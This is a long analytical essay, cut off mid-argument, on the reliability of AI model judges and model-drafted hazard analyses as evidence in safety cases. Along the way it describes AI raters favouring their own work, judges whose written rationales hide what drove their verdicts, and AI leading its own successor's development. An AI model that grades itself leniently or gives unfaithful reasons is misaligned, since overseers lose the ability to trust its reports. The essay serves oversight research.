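In September 2026 Anthropic published an index that estimates how much of its AI research and development its own model, Claude, does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the index's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

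According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic worked from internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic says its models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

Claude's ratings could be biased in either direction. If Claude is too generous about work that Claude did, it might read a log in which an engineer rescued a failing experiment and conclude that the AI had led, which would make the index too high. Work summaries written by Claude might also raise the index, because a rater that favours familiar text may accept them too easily. But self-attribution bias is strongest when a model has just done the work itself, which is not the case when it reads old Slack messages.

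Leniency towards Claude could lower or raise the index. A high score means that AI is closer to building its successor with little human control, which Anthropic presents as a reason for concern. A lenient rating model would choose a lower level if it treated a high one as unfavorable to Claude, but a higher level if it treated a high one as praise. The studies of leniency used labels of safe and unsafe, so they can't show which applies here.

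A small bias at the boundary between AL3 and AL4 ("leads") would have a large effect on the estimated share of work that Claude led, because at least 64% of the work was rated AL3. If the rater had moved one in ten AL3 tasks up to AL4 by mistake, and made no other errors, the true share would be about 19% instead of 26%. If it had instead moved one in four AL4 tasks down to AL3, the true share would be about 35%.

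The rise since February is probably more reliable than the level. A constant bias would have affected both months, and it probably couldn't have turned a flat trend into a rise from under 1% to 26%. But the August ratings could be more generous if Anthropic changed the rating model between the two months, or if Claude wrote more of the records in August.

The direction of a rater's bias affects whether a safety case can rely on its measurements. A company might argue that it doesn't need a safeguard yet because AI leads less than half of its research. If the rater tends to exaggerate the AI's role, the true share is lower than the measured one, which strengthens the argument. If the rater tends to understate it, the true share is higher and the argument may fail. Courts treat witnesses similarly, since a statement against the witness's own interest is often easier to believe.

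Asking staff instead might not be better. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. It also cited its own earlier research showing that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Outside raters could score a random sample of the same tasks, and Raj reports that Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators monitor key metrics.

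### Remedies and the evidence for them

The best-supported remedy is to have the judge work in a new conversation. In the tests by Khullar and colleagues, this restored the 99% figure for telling working patches from broken ones, with the same models and patches. It takes more compute than a follow-up question because the judge has to process the material again.

Using a different model as the judge also greatly reduced or removed self-attribution bias in most of the coding tests. The judge should probably come from another developer, because Spiliopoulou and colleagues, cited by Khullar and colleagues, found that models also favoured outputs from related models. Changing the judge may reduce self-preference only modestly. Roytburg and colleagues found that about nine tenths of the measured effect came from judges struggling with questions they had got wrong, and a new judge helps with that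 only if it finds those questions easier. Models from different families can also make the same errors.

Hiding the author's name is easy but doesn't do much to prevent self-preference. Panickssery and colleagues found that models preferred their own summaries even when the summaries had no names on them. When they added names and then swapped them, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to whichever summary carried their own name on one set of articles, but not clearly on the other. Llama 2 showed no clear change. Names are therefore worth hiding, but the judge may still respond to the style. Hiding them doesn't help with Anthropic's index, where the rater has to know what Claude did.

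The company should also leave the stakes out of the judge's instructions. Gupta and colleagues tested no remedies, but they compared how their judges behaved with and without a sentence about the stakes. The company can run the same comparison on its own judge to see whether the labels change. Even without such a sentence, a judge might guess the stakes from a rubric that is obviously part of a safety audit.

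Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before a verdict makes a judge less biased. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning made judges less likely to prefer their own wrong answers. Using the stricter control, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning reduced self-preference in some cases but increased it in several Qwen models. Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned and found no consistent change in its self-attribution bias.

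The company can test the effect of apologies and endorsements by taking harmful replies that people have already labelled, adding an apology or a doctor's approval, and counting how many verdicts change. Mammen and colleagues also reduced the influence of endorsements by adjusting a model's internal activity, but this requires internal access that most providers don't offer.

The most helpful step is to validate the judge on the assistant's own replies, using exactly the same prompt and format as in actual use. If the judge is lenient towards the assistant, its measured sensitivity will then be lower, and the correction formula will account for this. A company that wants to claim its assistant is safer than a competitor's also has to measure the judge's error rates on the competitor's replies, because they may differ.

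## Whether the model agrees with itself and with other judges

Walton's consistency question is whether a claim fits what other experts say. For a model judge, the first question is whether it gives the same verdict twice, which people seldom ask about human experts. The company can easily find out, because its judge can label reply 4,217 many times with no memory of its earlier verdicts.

A judge can contradict itself in four ways:

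- Across repeated runs: the company sends the same reply and rubric twice and gets "harmless", then "harmful".
- Across the order of the options: the judge picks reply A over reply B when A comes first, but picks B when B comes first.
- Between scores and choices: the judge gives A 4 out of 5 and B 3 out of 5, then picks B when it compares them directly.
- Across rewordings of the policy: the rubric forbids drug doses "unless they are printed on the packet". An editor moves that exception to a list at the top, and the verdict changes.

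The company's judge labels replies one at a time, so the effects of option order and conflicts between its choices and scores matter only if it also compares the assistant with a rival. Even without such a comparison, running the judge again or changing the wording could change the 120 flags.

### Repeated runs

A model's verdicts can vary even with its deliberate randomness switched off. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare two models' answers to 50 prompts, ten times each, with identical inputs. The judge gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 prompts. On the other ten prompts, a pair of runs disagreed about a third of the time on average, or 6.4% of the time across all 50. The same model won overall in all ten runs.

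Repeatability depends heavily on the task. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether AI agents had admitted leaving a review unfinished, and ran it eight times on each of 774 cases. All eight runs agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most of the disagreements were about the fine distinction between claiming to have finished and merely failing to mention the gap. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most reliable judge on the general benchmark MT-Bench, but it gave the same judgment in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

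### Order, scores and preferences

A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, but it would reverse every verdict when the order of the answers changed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a milder version of this among 14 judges. The small model Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable on both benchmarks tested, but swapping the order changed its verdict on 19% of items in one and 37% in the other. Swapping changed between 2% and 4% of verdicts for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

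Wang and colleagues measured how often a judge's scores conflict with its direct comparisons. With ratings out of 5, they conflicted in 23% of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B, 28% for GPT-4o and 37% for the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Part of this conflict comes from the coarse scale, because a pair also counts as a conflict if the judge gives both replies a 4 and then prefers one, even though it may think that one is only slightly better. Their TrustJudge method, which uses ratings out of 100 and averages the judge's possible ratings by probability, cut the rate to 15% for Llama 3.1 70B, but only to 23% for GPT-4o.

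They also looked for intransitive preferences. The clearest kind is a circle, in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Another kind involves ties: A ties with B and B with C, but the judge prefers A to C. Among sets of four replies, 11.7% contained at least one violation when GPT-4o was the judge, and among sets of five, 24.3% did. (A larger set offers more chances for one.)

Most violations involved ties. Wang and colleagues recorded a tie whenever the judge changed its choice when the order changed, so order effects probably caused many of these violations. To address this, they added up the judge's probabilities for each outcome over both orders and took the outcome with the highest total. This reduced GPT-4o's rates to 2.8% and 6.0%.

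### Rewording the policy

A safety judge should give the same verdict under two policies that mean the same thing. It should also change its verdicts when the policy really changes. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, turned this into a test with three principles:

- Rewording a policy without changing its meaning should not change verdicts.
- Making a policy more lenient should change verdicts from unsafe to safe, and hardly ever the other way.
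- Any remaining instability should fall on ambiguous cases, where people disagree too.

Weng and colleagues tested four small, cheap judges on records of what AI agents had done. For the first principle, they rewrote a safety policy by rearranging its sentences, swapping in synonyms, or moving its exceptions to the front. Three annotators checked that the rewrites preserved the policy's meaning, including its scope, strictness, and exceptions. They also ran the original policy three times so they could subtract the changes in judgment that occur even when the wording stays the same.

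| Judge | Changes on identical reruns | Extra changes, all equivalent rewrites | Extra changes, exceptions moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% |

The pooled effect was statistically significant for every judge except GPT-5.4 mini. Weng and colleagues give 9.1% as the largest effect of an equivalent rewrite, but in their detailed results, rearranging sentences changed 10.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts beyond the rerun rate.

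All four judges did well on the second principle. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, and only one verdict moved in the wrong direction. Weng and colleagues' own figures show that the judges responded much more strongly to real changes than to cosmetic ones, although they conclude that judges respond to both "with comparable strength". Still, when a single verdict changes after a policy edit, the company can't tell from the verdict whether the new meaning or the new wording caused it.

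On the third principle, between 18% and 43% of each judge's changes came from clear cases under equivalent rewrites. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model, the share was 31%, even though it showed no extra changes from rewording. Chance would produce about the same share, since half the cases were meant to be clear and three of the five rewrites preserved the meaning. The 31% therefore suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly as unstable on clear cases as on ambiguous ones, but not that the wording affected it.

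The ranking of judges also depended on the policy. GPT-5.4 mini was the least affected of the four small judges by rewrites of the first policy and the most affected by rewrites of a second. The company therefore has to run this test on its own rubric. If moving an exception in the rubric turned one in 200 of the judge's "harmless" verdicts into "harmful", the number of flags would rise from 120 to about 169. The correction formula with the old error rates would then give a harm rate of 1.5% instead of 0.88%, even though the assistant had not changed.

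### Why repeatability is not accuracy

Getting the same verdict across repeated runs or rewordings doesn't show that the verdict is right. A program that labels every reply "harmless" would pass any such test and miss every harmful reply. If the question has a right answer, though, contradictory verdicts do show that at least one of them is wrong.

Weng and colleagues describe an agent that correctly refused a clearly illegal request. A judge called the agent's behaviour unsafe in every run under the original policy, but called it safe when the policy listed its exceptions first. They rightly present this as a failure of stability. But from their description, "safe" seems to be the right answer, so the judge was apparently wrong in every run under the original policy.

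Running the judge many times and taking the majority verdict reduces noise, or errors that vary from run to run, but not bias, or errors that recur. Suppose the judge flags a certain harmful reply in 70% of runs. The majority of eleven independent runs will flag it 92% of the time. If the judge flags another harmful reply in only 30% of runs, voting raises the chance of missing it from 70% to 92%.

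The same is true of scores. If a judge's ratings have an average error b and vary between runs with variance v, then for the average of k independent runs:

expected squared error = b² + v/k

A judge that is on average two points too lenient, with a variance of 1, has an expected squared error of 5 on a single run and 4.01 when its scores are averaged over a hundred runs.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the judge's 50-run verdict with 95% probability. That 50-run verdict may itself be wrong. Eleven runs would mean 110,000 judgments for the company. If it uses a single run instead, the judge's measured sensitivity and specificity already reflect the variation between runs, provided the company also measured them with single runs.

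### Panels and independent errors

Rerunning one judge can't correct its recurring errors, so an obvious next step is to use a panel, a group of model judges that label the same items and usually decide by majority vote. The argument for panels goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each juror is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict. For example, if three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time.

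Judges are independent if one judge's mistake on a reply doesn't make another judge more likely to get that reply wrong. If all three judges are wrong about exactly the same replies, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as each judge alone, and the company gains no accuracy by paying for the other two.

Most panels fall somewhere between these extremes. To locate one, the company marks each judge right or wrong on items with known answers, and calculates the correlation of these errors for every pair of judges. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. With n judges and an average correlation of r:

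effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each judge's error has variance v, the average of n independent judges has variance v/n. A correlation of r between the judges' errors multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1) × r. The effective number is how many independent judges would give the same variance. Nine judges with r = 0.4 count as 9/4.2, or about two. Adding more judges with the same correlation can never raise the effective number above 1/r, which is 2.5 here.

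### How much models' errors overlap

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. For each of 1,000 items, the right answer was the most common choice among 100 human annotators. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a panel of independent judges with the same error rates.

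Using judges from different developers helped very little. Models from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different families. The most closely matched pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. Asking the models to reason first raised the average correlation to 0.46. Better weighting of the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall from independence.

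*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same overlap among more than 350 models answering questions themselves. In one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the wrong options. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. A company that buys judges from two different suppliers may therefore be getting two nearly identical judges.

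The overlap also grows as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after adjustment for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Kim and colleagues found the same trend.

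*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) extended this to recent judges, including their judgments of paired replies from a safety dataset. The table compares some of its panels with Kohli's and with one from *SynthAVE* (2026), which checked labels for online shopping.

| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
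| SynthAVE, shopping labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open models, general replies | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, safety | 3 | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier and open models, safety | 11 | 0.25 | 3.1 |

On the safety pairs, the three frontier judges were each right about 71% of the time, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time. Wrong labels in the dataset may explain part of the correlation between their errors. When a label is wrong, every judge that gets the pair right is marked wrong, so the judges appear to err together. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the labels at random and found little change, but they ran this check on the weaker open models. Wrong labels matter more for judges that rarely err, because they account for a larger share of those judges' apparent errors.

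Mixing strong and weak judges gave the highest effective number. It also gave the most accurate majority on the safety pairs, at 71.3%. On general replies, the majority of the three frontier judges alone was more accurate than the mixed panel's, at 93.3% against 91.5%. A weak judge's errors may be independent only because it makes many that the other judges don't. The effective number measures how much the judges' errors overlap, so the company still has to measure how often the majority is right.

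A panel sometimes outperforms every one of its members, as the panel of 21 judges in *SynthAVE* did. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote can't show which model is right.

Overlapping errors also affect the statistics. If three judges each label the company's 10,000 replies, they produce 30,000 verdicts on only 10,000 replies. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of replies and tested whether ten judges favoured one side. In 28% of the draws for one type of task, the result was significant only if they treated all 1,000 votes as separate observations.

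### Human panels

Human experts also share training and blind spots. If ten other geologists had all shared Margolis's belief about magnesium, asking them about the Getty kouros would have added little to asking him. It took a chemist to correct that belief.

Still, people's judgments may overlap less than models' do. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators counted as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies an average correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. The comparison probably makes the humans look more independent than they are, because it treats them as interchangeable, which hides any habits that some of them share, and defines the right answer as the majority view of the same group. Specialists who learned from the same textbooks might overlap more.

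A regulator who worries about this can look for an expert with a different background. That is harder with models, because a few developers make the most capable ones and train them on much of the same text. When the other experts are models, anyone asking Walton's question should therefore also ask how likely the models would be to agree if the claim were false.

### What disagreement within a panel is good for

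Disagreement is more useful than agreement for finding replies that a person should read. In Kohli's test, the panel was right on 90.9% of the items where it was unanimous, but on only 63.1% of the others. Rewording also seems to change different judges' verdicts on different cases. Weng and colleagues found that, for any two judges, the sets of cases whose verdicts changed under rewording overlapped by less than a fifth. A second judge can therefore expose some errors caused by the first judge's reading of the rubric.

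The first judge missed 18 of the 88 harmful replies. If the company added a second judge with the same sensitivity (0.80) and specificity (0.995), and the two judges' misses were independent, the second would catch about 14 of those 18. If their misses had a correlation of 0.6, as the frontier judges' errors did on safety pairs, the chance that both miss a harmful reply would be 0.2² + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 13.6%. The second judge would then catch only about six of the 18, and both would miss the other 12.

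A person could read every reply that either judge flags, fewer than 180, starting with those on which the judges disagree. People should also read a random sample of the roughly 9,800 replies that both judges passed. A sample of 1,000 would contain about one of the 12 missed replies, which is enough to suggest that such misses are rare but not to find the rest.

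## The evidence behind a verdict

Two model judges may both pass the same reply without anyone knowing what in the reply supports their verdict. Walton's backup evidence question is whether an expert's assertion rests on evidence, which other people can examine. Margolis based his opinion of the Getty kouros on evidence, so Kastner could test it.

The expertise question concerns a judge's general record, while the backup evidence question concerns a single verdict. A judge that labels 99.3% of replies correctly might receive only the first half of reply 4,217 because of a software fault, and its verdict on that reply would then be poorly supported. An unreliable judge might flag a reply and quote a dose that any pharmacist can see is dangerous, and that verdict would be credible despite the judge's record.

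### Whether the judge used its material

A judge can receive the whole conversation and rubric and still ignore part of them. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13 judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three models built for safety work. In the main tests, the judges labelled users' requests as safe or unsafe.

One experiment gave the judges 194 English requests containing slang or events from after July 2024, which is close to the end of many of the judges' training data. People had written the requests so that judging their safety required understanding the new term. Adding a short explanation of the term raised the judges' average F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, by 0.06, or about 10%. Adding an explanation from a different request made little difference, so the judges could use relevant information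 and disregard the rest.

Explanations didn't consistently help the judges on 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, probably because most of the judges already understood the local references. Judges changed their verdicts more often when a request contained rare words. An unchanged verdict isn't necessarily a fault, since the judge may have understood the request without the explanation.

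The judges did much worse when the definition of "unsafe" changed. The original policy allowed neutral information about topics such as self-harm and sex. One variant made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made every mention of a listed topic unsafe, even a request for self-harm support services. These variants required the judges to change more than 15% of their verdicts on the multilingual requests, but the judges changed about 5% on average. Removing the definition changed their accuracy by only about two percentage points. They seem to have been applying a boundary learned in training, regardless of the prompt.

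This isn't because the judges can't follow instructions. When Alloula and colleagues defined only ball sports as unsafe, most judges labelled more than 95% of a set of sports conversations correctly. The judges also changed more than twice as many verdicts when the prompt renamed "unsafe" and "safe" as categories 1 and 2 and didn't mention safety. But renaming is not a dependable fix. It improved accuracy under the new definitions in eight of ten comparisons, but in one it cut accuracy from 68% to 49%, which is no better than chance.

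These results seem to conflict with those of Weng and colleagues, whose four judges responded strongly when a strict policy became lenient. One possible reason is that those judges assessed the actions of AI agents, where a model's leanings from training may be weaker than on sex or self-harm. The newer study also required judges to answer without explaining, which may have given some of them little chance to work through an unfamiliar policy.

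Developers may deliberately make a judge model resist instructions to drop its built-in standards, because a judge that drops them readily is easier to manipulate. But this resistance is a problem for a company with its own rubric. Suppose the rubric allows a model to give drug doses that match the packet. If the judge ignores this exception, its verdicts are evidence about what the judge's developer considers harmful, even though the company cited them as evidence about compliance with its own rubric.

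The company can check whether the judge uses the exception by reversing it and rerunning the judge on replies that contain packet doses. If the verdicts stay the same, the judge isn't using that part of the rubric. A similar test can show whether the judge uses the conversation. If a user mentions being fourteen before asking for a strict diet, deleting her age should sometimes change the verdict on the reply. Alloula and colleagues cite earlier work in which common safety judges missed many harms that depended on who the user was. They also found no significant correlation between a judge's accuracy and how readily it follows a new definition, so ordinary validation may not expose this weakness.

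### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Many judges also return a rationale, a written reason for the verdict. A rationale is faithful if it reflects what produced the verdict. Researchers usually test this by adding something irrelevant to the prompt and checking whether the verdict changes and, if it does, whether the rationale mentions the addition.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI judges on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. Each pair carried invented labels, such as a date of 1950 for one answer and 2025 for the other, which were then swapped. Swapping the dates changed GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first factual answer by 30 percentage points, but its rationales never mentioned the dates. On the creative texts, the same swap changed Claude 3 Haiku's rate by 71 points, and its rationales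 never mentioned the dates either.

A judge's mention of a label didn't show that the label had affected its choice. Qwen3 referred to the authors' supposed ethnicity in 46% of its rationales for factual answers, although swapping those labels moved its choices by only 3 points. An auditor who searched the rationales for bias would have worried about ethnicity and overlooked the dates. The prompt also listed the choice before the reason, and a model writes its output in order, so the reason cannot have influenced the choice. All six judges are now old models.

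Having a judge reason before it answers helps only to a degree. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises research in which reasoning models were more faithful than other models but still far from perfect. In one of the studies it cites, reasoning models that had relied on a hint acknowledged it less than 20% of the time. The judge described earlier, which apparently never mentioned the stakes in its reasoning, fits this pattern. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a developer can't assume that one measurement will hold elsewhere.

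*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning of models that gave opposite answers to the same question. Reasoning for opposite answers was still 96% as similar as reasoning for matching answers, and GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer. A model's reasoning is weak evidence for its verdict if nearly the same paragraph can precede both "harmful" and "harmless".

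A rationale can accurately show what a model relied on and still be a bad reason for its verdict. Namazov and colleagues extracted the passages that a small legal classifier relied on when it predicted human rights violations. The passages scored well on tests of faithfulness, which check whether the classifier gives the same answer from the passages alone and a different answer without them. But they differed substantially from the passages that legal experts considered important.

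### What a rationale is still good for

A rationale can point a reader to facts she can check. Suppose the judge flags a reply because it "tells an adult to take 2 grams of paracetamol at once, twice the maximum on the packet". The reader can check that the reply says 2 grams and that the maximum on the packet is 1 gram. If both are true, the verdict has support, even if the judge flagged the reply for its rude tone. A program can do part of this checking by searching the reply for every passage the judge quotes. If a quoted passage isn't there, that is a good reason to distrust the verdict.

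Rationales are less useful for verdicts of "harmless". If the rationale is "The reply contains no dangerous advice", there is no specific passage to look up, so a reviewer has to read the whole reply to check it. The company has 9,880 "harmless" verdicts and only 120 "harmful" ones.

A company can make rationales easier to check by asking the judge model to quote its evidence before it gives a verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small judge models quote evidence from two summaries, score the summaries using only those quotations, and then choose the better summary. They showed the judges false labels saying who wrote each summary, and later revealed the true ones. After the correction, judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases with an ordinary prompt, and in 5% to 22% when the quotations were fixed in advance.

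Part of the improvement probably came from ties. Most of the tests compared two versions of the same content, and judges that quoted first called 82% to 94% of these pairs equal when they saw no labels. Those verdicts were correct, but a judge that always answered "tie" would look even more stable. Tapwal and colleagues tested only summaries and reported no confidence intervals, so the method needs testing on harm judgments before a safety case relies on it.

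### Outcomes that need no judge

Some claims can be tested without relying on anyone's opinion of the text. If a judge approves a software patch, an engineer can run the program and see whether the fault is gone. If a report concludes that an interlock limits a radiation beam, a technician can measure the beam. These tests cover only the conditions someone thought to try, but the judge's mistakes can't affect the results.

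A program can also mark answers that have one correct form. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) used fixed rules to score 10,890 answers consisting of numbers, dates, names or sets of items. Accuracy was 46.8% by the rules and 47.3% by a model judge. Similar averages can hide errors that cancel out, but the two scores also differed by less than one percentage point for each type of answer. The comparison left out free-text answers because the rules couldn't score them.

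The company's replies are free text, but a program could still compare any doses in them with a table of maximum doses, or check that a crisis line's number is real. The company needs people to read replies for problems a program couldn't detect, such as cruelty to a frightened teenager.

### Blind re-reading

The re-reading should use a random sample of replies from the same run. That way, unlike the correction formula, it doesn't depend on error rates measured on other replies.

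Readers should not see the judge's verdicts or rationales. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that people who only correct a model's judgments start approving them without checking. The company can prevent this by removing the labels and shuffling the 120 flagged replies with a sample of unflagged ones.

Published checks are often small. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), two of the researchers applied the judge's criteria to a random sample of 235 replies and found strong agreement with the judge. This reasonably supported the study's comparison of error rates. But even perfect agreement on 235 replies couldn't rule out a judge error rate of 1%, which is the company's entire margin.

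The results should show whether the judge more often accepts bad answers or rejects good ones. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers to legal questions. In 10.8% of cases the judge rejected an answer that people accepted, and in 0.9% it accepted one that they rejected. People therefore disagreed with about 28% of its rejections but only about 1.4% of its acceptances. A reader who saw only the 88.3% would rely too heavily on the judge's rejections and not enough on its acceptances.

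Human readers don't always know the answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2026), whose paper *No Free Labels* is about the limits of judges without human grounding, published human labels for models' answers to finance and other questions. People could choose "Not sure", and sometimes did, as on a question about the yields of two bonds. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) finds that the common validation methods that reduce several people's ratings to a single correct label can select judges that perform up to 34% worse than those chosen by other methods. The company should therefore keep the "Not sure" labels and decide before the reading how to count them. In a safety case, the cautious choice is to count them as harmful.

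### The rule of three

Suppose readers confirm that 70 of the 120 flagged replies are harmful. They also read 300 of the 9,880 unflagged replies, chosen at random, and find none harmful. The company has found harm in 0.7% of the 10,000 replies, but the true rate could be higher because no one has read the other 9,580 unflagged replies.

However, nobody has read the other 9,580 replies. If a share q of the unflagged replies is harmful, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all harmless is:

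(1 − q)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−nq)

This chance falls to 5% when n × q is about 3. After n clean readings, the company can say with 95% confidence that q is at most 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 clean readings, the limit is 1%, or 99 of the unflagged replies. Adding the 70 confirmed harmful replies gives 169, so the harm rate could be as high as 1.7%. The claim could still be true, but the readings don't establish it.

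For the total to stay below 100, the judge must have missed fewer than 30 harmful replies. That is about 0.3% of the unflagged pool, so the company needs about 1,000 clean readings. A single harmful reply in the sample raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n:

| Unflagged replies read | Harmful ones found | Most that the judge could have missed | Highest total harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 99 | 1.7% |
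| 300 | 1 | 156 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 30 | just under 1% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 47 | 1.2% |
| 1,600 | 1 | 29 | just under 1% |

A sample of 1,000 replies with no harmful ones is also hard to get. If the judge had missed only seven harmful replies, a random sample of that size would more likely than not contain at least one of them. If it had missed 18, as in the earlier calculations, the chance of a clean sample would be about 15%. The harm rate would then be 0.88%, so the claim would be true, but the company would usually fail to establish it this way. It would have to read nearly 4,000 of the unflagged replies to have an even chance of success.

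These limits also assume that the readers notice every harm. If they catch only 80% of harmful replies, 300 clean readings count as about 240, and the upper limit on the harm rate rises from 1.7% to 1.9%. Having two people read each reply would help, provided they don't miss the same harms.

Finally, the limits apply only to these 10,000 replies. Even if perfect readers checked them all and found exactly 88 harmful ones, the 95% upper limit on the assistant's underlying harm rate would be about 1.05%, because another 10,000 replies might contain more. To claim a rate below 1% for future replies of the same kind, the company would need to find no more than 83 harmful replies.

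## Hazard analyses drafted by models

The company could look for what its judge had missed by having people read a sample of the 9,880 replies that the judge passed. An engineer who asks a model to draft a hazard analysis has no similar set to check for omitted hazards, because the draft contains only the hazards that the model listed.

### STPA on a water heater

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that examines the control actions in a system. It looks for unsafe interactions as well as broken parts, because a system can cause an accident while every part works as designed. For example, the software of the Airbus at Warsaw kept the brakes off, as its specification required.

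Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, applied part of the method to a simple water heater. A controller turns on a heating element by sending it an "enable" signal, and a thermometer reports the water temperature to the controller. A full analysis has four steps:

1. Losses and hazards: engineers decide what they want to prevent, such as someone getting scalded. They then name the states of the system that could lead to it in the worst conditions, such as water leaving the tank at more than 90°C.
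2. Control structure: they draw a diagram of what controls what, and what feedback each controller gets.
3. Unsafe control actions (UCAs): they take each control action and ask whether it could lead to a hazard in any of four ways.
4. Loss scenarios: they work out what could cause each UCA, or what could stop a correct action from having its effect.

For the "enable" signal, the third step might look like this:

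| Type of UCA | Example | Could the water exceed 90°C? |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The controller sends no signal when the water is cold | No |
| Provided | The controller sends the signal when the water is already close to 90°C | Yes |
| Wrong time or order | The controller sends the signal before fresh cold water has entered the tank | Possibly |
| Wrong duration | The controller keeps sending the signal after the water is hot enough | Yes |

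A loss scenario for the last row might be that limescale on the thermometer makes it read 50°C when the water is at 95°C. In another scenario, the controller stops the signal on time but a stuck relay keeps the heater on.

The lists grow quickly because each control action has four types of UCA and each UCA can have four kinds of loss scenario. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that a system with only 20 control actions could have 80 UCAs and 320 loss scenarios. Engineers therefore have most reason to want a model's help with the last two steps. In the framework that Raeisdanaei and colleagues built, people do the first two steps and a model drafts the others for them to review. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) have a model draft every step from a short description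 of the system.

### Testimony by silence

If a model's draft lists three unsafe control actions for the heater, a reviewer can check each one against the diagram. But readers will also take the list as testimony that there is no fourth, although the draft doesn't state this. They would do the same with a hazard list written by a person.

In the first row of the table, failing to heat the water looks harmless because overheating is the only hazard listed. But *Legionella* bacteria, which can cause a severe form of pneumonia, grow well in a tank that stays lukewarm. The analysis would miss this hazard even if every row of the table were correct.

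Silence is evidence only if the source would probably have mentioned the hazard. If a heating engineer with twenty years' experience raises no concern about a valve, that is some reason to think the valve is safe. To draw the same conclusion from a model's draft, the company needs to know what share of real hazards such drafts usually include. If a draft contains n real UCAs and the model finds a share r of those that exist, the number missing is:

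n × (1 − r) / r

If a draft lists 40 real unsafe control actions (UCAs), a reviewer can't tell from the draft alone whether the model found 80% of all the real UCAs and missed 10, or found half and missed 40.

Completeness matters because of the argument at the top of many safety cases, which Yuan and Kelly call the argument from hazard avoidance:

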